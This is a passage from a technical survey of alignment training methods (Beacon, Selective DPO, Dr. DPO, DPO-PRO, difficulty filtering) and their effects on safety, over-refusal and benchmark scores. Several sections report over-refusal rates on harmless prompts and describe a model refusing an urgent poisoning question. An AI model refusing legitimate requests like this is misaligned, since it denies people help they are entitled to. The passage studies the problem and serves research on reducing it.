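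To fix this, they mixed in ordinary harmless requests and ambiguous ones that only sound harmful, and they used separate rewards, scoring responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to the others for helpfulness. The resulting models had a better trade-off between safety and refusals than models trained on the same prompts with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or reinforcement learning without reasoning. Raising the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% made the model safer but also made it refuse more, so a developer can adjust that share to choose a balance. Adding the ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

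Kim and colleagues tested safety with four kinds of attack, none of which was the search that had produced the mined prompts, so the improvement extended to other ways of provoking failures. How much of it came from mining is less clear, because the other 1,200 harmful prompts were from public datasets that also contain disguised requests. The main comparisons vary the fine-tuning, the rewards and the harmless prompts, but not the mined prompts.

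### What separate rewards recover

How much a model over-refuses depends on the model as well as the data. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, two Qwen3 models refused 0.8% and 2.0% of harmless XSTest prompts after plain GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused 6.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter version refused 25.6%, up from 0.4% before training. Supervised training on plain refusals led to much higher rates, between 32% and 50%.

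The paper's own method, Beacon, deals first with harmful prompts on which every sample fails. In its tests, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. Beacon adds a term that trains the policy to imitate a safe reference response, whether or not any sample was safe:

$$J_{\text{harmful}}=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference response and $T$ is its length in tokens (words or parts of words). In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 10.2% to 14.4%.

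Two measures mentioned earlier bring the refusals down: separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and a KL penalty on harmless prompts only. The rewards are built from scores for safety $r_s$, usefulness $r_u$ and honesty $r_o$:

$$R=\begin{cases}r_s & \text{if the prompt is harmful}\\[2pt] \min\!\big(r_s,\ \tfrac13(r_s+r_u+r_o)\big) & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.9 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. If only safety counted, the refusal would win. Under this rule it gets 0.67 and the helpful answer gets 0.92. The table shows the effect of each measure:

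| Version of Beacon | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Safe reference responses, neither remedy | 14.4% |
| With the KL penalty on harmless prompts | 7.8% |
| With separate rewards | 6.6% |
| With both | 1.2% |

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so refusals fell from 36 to 3. The paper reports that the average safety error rate also fell slightly, from 2.36% to 1.88%, but the 2.36% can't be right if this is the same average as in the main results. That average covers four tests, including XSTest, and a 14.4% error rate on XSTest would by itself bring it to 3.6%.

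Four kinds of automated attack also succeeded less often after training with the full method, at 1.3% on average compared with 11.8% after plain GRPO. Like the result from Kim and colleagues, this is evidence about new ways of disguising a request, but it doesn't show what would happen with a type of harm missing from training.

### When harmless look-alikes are not enough

The multilingual training of Neuwinger and colleagues included matched harmless prompts from the start, and supervised fine-tuning still increased refusals. The table shows how often models refused harmless versions of the test requests, averaged over the languages other than English:

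| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

DPO helped because it trained on the mistakes that the fine-tuned model was still making. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 preference pairs came from harmless prompts, since the model now rarely complied with harmful requests. DPO was in effect a second round of mining, and most of the failures it found were needless refusals. It worked well for Apertus and Llama but left Olmo with seven times its original rate of needless refusals.

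These rates may be too high, because some of the refusals may have been reasonable. People who reviewed a sample of the prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell by 7 to 16 points over the two stages of training. The team thinks this may be due to the quality of the general instruction data.

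In nearly all of these experiments on policies, the right response to a mined prompt was a refusal or a safe alternative. But refusing to help a parent whose child has swallowed a farm chemical is a dangerous failure. A system that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless might classify the parent's message as harmful because it mentions poison, and separate rewards for the two classes would then train the model to give less information. To mine this kind of failure, a developer would need toxicologists to write or approve the responses, people who know the chemicals' local names in Tigrinya, and a test with chemicals that were not in the training data.

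## When difficult examples make alignment worse

Most of the methods so far give extra weight to examples the model handles badly. In several experiments, however, leaving out the hardest examples produced a better model. Both approaches can work, because a high loss has several possible causes and extra weight helps with only some of them.

### Dropping the hardest preference pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of a preference pair in two ways. The first is its learned step, the point in DPO training after which the policy's margin on the pair stays above 0.4. They tracked 300 held-out pairs through 40 training runs, training four models on ten subsets of the data each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, so a pair's difficulty doesn't depend much on the particular run.

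Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which takes a lot of computation. The second measure, validation loss, takes less. The team split the dataset into two random halves, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the other half. They did this for three random splits, training six models in total, and averaged the three losses for each pair. Validation loss correlated with the learned step at about 0.93.

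They then trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner mix from Argilla. They trained each model on the pairs in random order, from easiest to hardest, or with the hardest 40% or 50% left out. Training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. The easy pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not the order.

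Selective DPO, a method built on this result, trains on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest validation loss. The table shows win rates on two general benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 also has a version that corrects for the judge's preference for long responses.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
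| Mistral-7B, DPO with suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO with suspect labels flipped | 15.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 9–16% refers to the first column, where the differences are 9.8 and 16.4 points. The length correction reduces these to 6.7 and 12.0 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. They also chose the 50% cut after seeing results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, but that probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because Arena-Hard scores rose too.

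The best difficulty cutoff depends on model size. In a separate experiment on the Argilla data, with ten runs per model, performance peaked when the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, the 7-billion model on 71% and the 14-billion model on 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the remaining pairs are too difficult for each model to learn.

### Whether the hard pairs were just mislabelled

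Wrong labels on the hard pairs would be a simpler explanation. To test this, the team flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and retrained Mistral-7B. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs.

This rules out nearly all of the hard labels being wrong, but many still could be. If 30% of the hard pairs have wrong labels, flipping every label corrects those but makes the other 70% wrong, so the flipped data is worse than the original.

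The "suspect labels" rows in the table are a better test, because a reward model selected which labels to flip. The gains were under a point, which suggests that wrong labels aren't the main problem, provided the reward model could detect them. But hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla data. The paper's appendix also shows the three Argilla pairs with the highest validation loss and describes two of them as incorrectly labelled. In one, a user asks for punctuation in a short travel headline. The response labelled as better adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, while the one labelled as worse only punctuates the headline.

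### What the win rates leave out

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to 805 general requests. If eight of those requests were emergencies and the model went from winning all eight to losing all eight, its overall win rate would drop by only about one point, and a gain of 10 or 16 points elsewhere would hide the drop. The paper doesn't report separate results for harmful requests or other high-stakes prompts, so it can't show how dropping hard pairs affects safety on them.

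Mathematics often appears among the hard pairs, and all four models scored lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Mistral dropped from 30.4% to 14.5% and Llama from 54.8% to 48.8%, while the other two lost less than 3 points. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's fall partly to the missing hard examples and partly to conversational answers that the automatic marker couldn't parse. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, Mistral recovered to 28.6%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, three of the four models lost between 1 and 2.3 points.

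Filtering out difficult examples could also remove good data in rare languages. One of the pairs that the paper prints from around the 60th percentile of validation loss is a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Its label is correct, but a developer who kept only the easiest half of the data would discard it. Rare pairs are also likely to look harder than they are, because each scoring model trains on only half of the data. If a dataset has six Tigrinya pairs about emergencies, each model trains on about three of them and is then tested on the others. These pairs may have a high validation loss even if the model could easily learn the skill from 300 examples.

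### Four causes of a high loss

The DPO loss on a pair is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy's implicit scores give to the marked winner. These are typical losses for four kinds of problem:

| Cause | Example | $p$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The policy is 95% sure of the better response, but the label marks the other one | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Neglected skill | Everyday prompts have taught the policy to prefer confident answers, and here the better response says to call a doctor | 0.12 | 2.1 |
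| Real disagreement | 60% of people prefer one joke, and this labeller preferred the other | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Task beyond the model | The policy can't tell which of two long calculations is right | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss on a pair stays at 0.69 if the policy has learned nothing about it. The loss rises far above that only if training has moved the policy towards the response labelled as worse. Either the label is wrong or the policy has learned something false. A developer should correct the label in the first case and give the pair more weight in the second, but the loss alone doesn't show which case applies.

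The other two causes can be harder to recognize. Training on other pairs can also push the policy towards guessing confidently at a calculation it can't do.

### Methods that trust the model over the label

The total-variation weights and Prompt-GDRO both raise the weight of examples with a high loss, which makes sense if the model is usually the one at fault. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, started from the opposite assumption. Their method, Dr. DPO, is meant for data with flipped labels. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair, the method minimizes

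$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]$$

Differentiating this shows which pairs gain weight:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\nabla\ell\big],\qquad w=\frac{e^{-\ell/\beta'}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]}$$

The weight $w$ falls as the loss rises. Among the distributions near the training data, the formula therefore gives the one with the lowest loss, although the paper describes this as optimizing for the worst case. The exponential weights of an ordinary KL ball have the same form with the opposite sign, so they rise with the loss.

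Because $e^{-\ell}=p$, the weight is proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}$, which is $p$ at the default $\beta'=1$. A large $\beta'$ reduces the method to ordinary DPO, and a small one gives weight only to the easiest pairs. In the paper's example, with $\beta'=0.1$, two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get weights of about 2 and 0.

DPO's gradient already multiplies each pair by $1-p$. The next table combines that factor with each method's weights, using $\beta'=1$ for Dr. DPO and a temperature of 1 for the KL ball. The columns omit the final rescaling, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

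| Margin | Ordinary DPO | KL ball | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 55 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 7.4 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Dr. DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the policy has no strong preference between the two responses. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of 4 has no more influence than one it ranks correctly by the same margin. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but it also stops correct labels from fixing its wrong rankings on a neglected skill.

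Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the dataset's marked winner:

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
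|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did better in every column. It also helped on the original labels, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset already contains errors. The last column is odd because flipping 40% of the labels raised Dr. DPO's win rate by 5 points while its accuracy fell by 7 points. The win rate may be too noisy to show how much the method helps.

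Dr. DPO is also well suited to random flips, because every flipped pair has many correctly labelled pairs like it. The policy learns the right pattern from those pairs and then discounts the exceptions. A rare kind of prompt may not have enough similar pairs for this to work. If labellers made the same mistake on each of the few Tigrinya emergency prompts, the policy could learn that mistake instead.

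### Robustness to uncertain labels and outliers

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, deal with disagreement directly. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps the weight of each pair the same and allows only its label to be uncertain. Let $q$ be the estimated share of people who prefer the first response. The method trains on the least favourable share within a certain distance,

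$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where the sign is whichever raises the policy's loss and $\hat p$ stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy prefers the first response and $\rho=0.1$. For a pair of jokes with $q=0.6$, the worst-case share is 0.45, so the policy no longer has a reason to favour either joke. For advice about a poisoning with $q=0.95$, it is 0.88, and the preference remains clear. DPO-PRO therefore discourages confidence only where people disagree. It needs several votes per pair or a judge that gives probabilities. With a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method is the same as DPO.

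On UltraFeedback, the team trained a small Phi-3 model and had GPT-4o-mini compare its responses with the dataset's preferred responses. With the original labels, the best version of DPO-PRO won 43.2% of comparisons, against 43.8% for DPO and 44.9% for Dr. DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, it won 35.2%, against 36.2% for DPO and 38.8% for Dr. DPO. It beat both only with 60% flipped, winning 29.0% against 27.0% for DPO and 25.5% for Dr. DPO. At that rate most of the labels are reversed, so a method can score higher just by learning less from them.

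A third approach is to discard a few suspicious examples and protect the rest. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that DRO performed poorly on large real-world tasks and was unstable, partly because it is sensitive to outliers. Their remedy filters out the worst-fitting examples at every update, according to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024). For example, a developer might drop the 5 pairs with the highest loss from a batch of 100 and train on the 20 with the highest loss among the remaining 95.

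Zhai and colleagues report better performance and stability than with plain DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that the algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and that its filter can fail even at estimating a simple average. A more basic problem for rare prompts is that the 5 discarded pairs could be the only ones in the batch about poisoning.

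### Lucky answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a hard prompt can hurt training even when its answer key is correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* sorted math problems by how many of a model's eight attempts at each were correct before training. Medium problems produced the largest gains, and the hardest produced the smallest. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset.

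To see why, the researchers trained the model on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard ones helped too, but many lowered accuracy, sometimes below its level before training. In one geometry problem, the model gave the right answer, 40, with no reasoning. The grader checked only the final answer, so it rewarded the guess. GRPO reinforces a lucky guess on a hard problem more strongly than a proper solution to an easier one because it gives the largest advantages to rare successes.

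An unreliable judge makes this worse. Suppose a judge approves every good response and 5% of bad ones. If the policy gives good advice half the time, about 95% of the approved responses are good. If it gives good advice about the swallowed farm chemical 1% of the time, only about 17% of the approved responses are good, so training mostly reinforces bad advice.

The hard problems still contained something useful. The researchers rewrote each one by hiding a number in the question, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number. These are percentages of test problems solved:

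| Training data | AMC | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 41.0% | 72.2% | 10.0% | 25.4% | 34.8% |
| Hard problems | 39.8% | 65.0% | 3.3% | 15.8% | 30.7% |
| Hard problems, rewritten | 43.4% | 68.4% | 13.3% | 26.5% | 32.7% |

Training on the rewritten problems beat training on the originals on all five tests, and beat training on the full dataset on three. One of those three is AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point lead there is a single problem. Each original had several rewritten versions, so some of the gain may come from the extra variety. The result suggests that when a task is beyond the model, training on an easier version can work better than giving the original more weight.

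Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, tested how this depends on model size. They used GRPO to train three Qwen2.5 models on MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty, and compared training on all five levels with training on the first three:

| Model size | Accuracy, levels 1–3 only | Accuracy, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
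| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

For the middle model, leaving out the hardest problems improved accuracy even on such problems, from 24.9% to 29.0% at level 4 and from 12.5% to 14.9% at level 5. A random sample of the same size from all five levels did worse than the full dataset, so the smaller size doesn't explain the improvement. For the 3-billion-parameter model, leaving out the hard problems still helped at level 4 but lowered accuracy at level 1 from 75.8% to 70.9%.

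Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more, but they didn't test models that large. Experiments by Gan and colleagues offer some support for this. Extra weight on hard problems helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, though only on problems the models could sometimes solve.

### Prompts that two training recipes left out

Developers of larger models have also removed prompts from preference training because the reward model couldn't score them reliably. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. RLHF often became unstable, and sometimes collapsed, when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data. NVIDIA therefore used only prompts from that data and excluded mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, including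 mathematics had lowered the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 2%.

The model learned those subjects in later stages, where a program could check the answers. During RLHF, the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning still improved on the AIME 2025 mathematics test, from 72.8% to 75.0%. Its score for following exact instructions fell from 70.8% to 50.1% because the reward model's preferences conflicted with strict constraints. After the later stages, that score was 90.2%.

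Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, report a similar decision for a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon. They decided against taking RLHF prompts from HelpSteer3, a public dataset with varied and complex instructions. The reward model scored these prompts unreliably, and during training the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also left out prompts that required the model to satisfy complex constraints or act as an agent. The final stage used 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

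In another experiment, the team tested GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn small scoring errors into large advantages. When they removed the division while training the model to search the web, its success rate on held-out questions ranged from 55.8% to 64.8% over the run, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% with the division.

Both teams excluded prompts because the reward was unreliable, not because the prompts were difficult. NVIDIA trained on its excluded subjects later, with a better source of reward. No program can check advice about a swallowed chemical, so a developer who leaves such prompts out of RLHF needs to train the model on them another way, such as with responses written by toxicologists. Otherwise the model's behaviour on them depends on what carries over from other prompts. Neither team's benchmark results include a safety test, so they don't show how well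 this carryover works for rare emergencies.

### Sorting a pile of high-loss examples

A developer can find out why examples have a high loss before deciding what to do with them. For example, the developer could take the 1,000 pairs with the highest validation loss from a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs and examine a random sample of 100.

1. Relabel the sample. Five people judge each pair without seeing the original label. For questions about medicines, they should be pharmacists.
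2. Check how far they agree. Four or five matching votes count as agreement, and a three-to-two split counts as a real difference of opinion.
3. Compare a larger model trained on the same data. If it ranks a pair correctly, the data contains enough information to learn from. If it fails too, the data probably has too few examples of that kind.
4. For subjects where the larger model succeeds, give a copy of the smaller model some extra training on similar pairs and test it on new ones. Improvement points to a neglected skill, and no improvement suggests that the task is beyond the model.
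5. Raise the weight only of high-stakes pairs that the model can learn, and cap it, for example at five times the normal weight.

The 100 pairs might turn out like this:

| Finding | Pairs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | 28 | Correct it and keep the normal weight |
| People disagree | 22 | Train on the share of votes, with no extra weight |
| The label is right, but the larger model fails too | 18 | Collect more examples or write demonstrations |
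| The larger model succeeds, but extra training doesn't help the smaller one | 14 | Use easier versions or the larger model |
| Extra training helps, and the stakes are low | 6 | Keep the normal weight |
| Extra training helps, and the stakes are high | 12 | Raise the weight, up to the cap |

Only 12 of the 100 sampled pairs should get extra weight. At that rate, about 120 of all 1,000 pairs would qualify, but the sample is small, so the true number could be from 70 to 200. If the 12 pairs are all about medicines with similar names, the developer can search the other 900 for that subject and have pharmacists check the matches.

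Counting all 1,000 pairs five times without sorting them would raise the wrong labels' share of the total weight from about 3% to 10%. Dropping all 1,000, as Selective DPO would, would remove the wrong labels but also the 120 pairs the model most needs. Sorting the pairs first and then counting those 120 five times would raise their share from 1.2% to 5.7%.

The cap matters because some wrong labels will get through. When opinion is evenly divided, at least four of five people will still agree 38% of the time by chance, so it is worth collecting a few more votes on pairs before giving them extra weight. If 6 of the 120 labels are still wrong, capping weights at five limits them to 0.3% of the total weight. Under exponential weights with a temperature of 0.5 and no cap, a wrong label with a loss of 3.0 would count about 150 times as much as an ordinary pair with a loss of 0.5.
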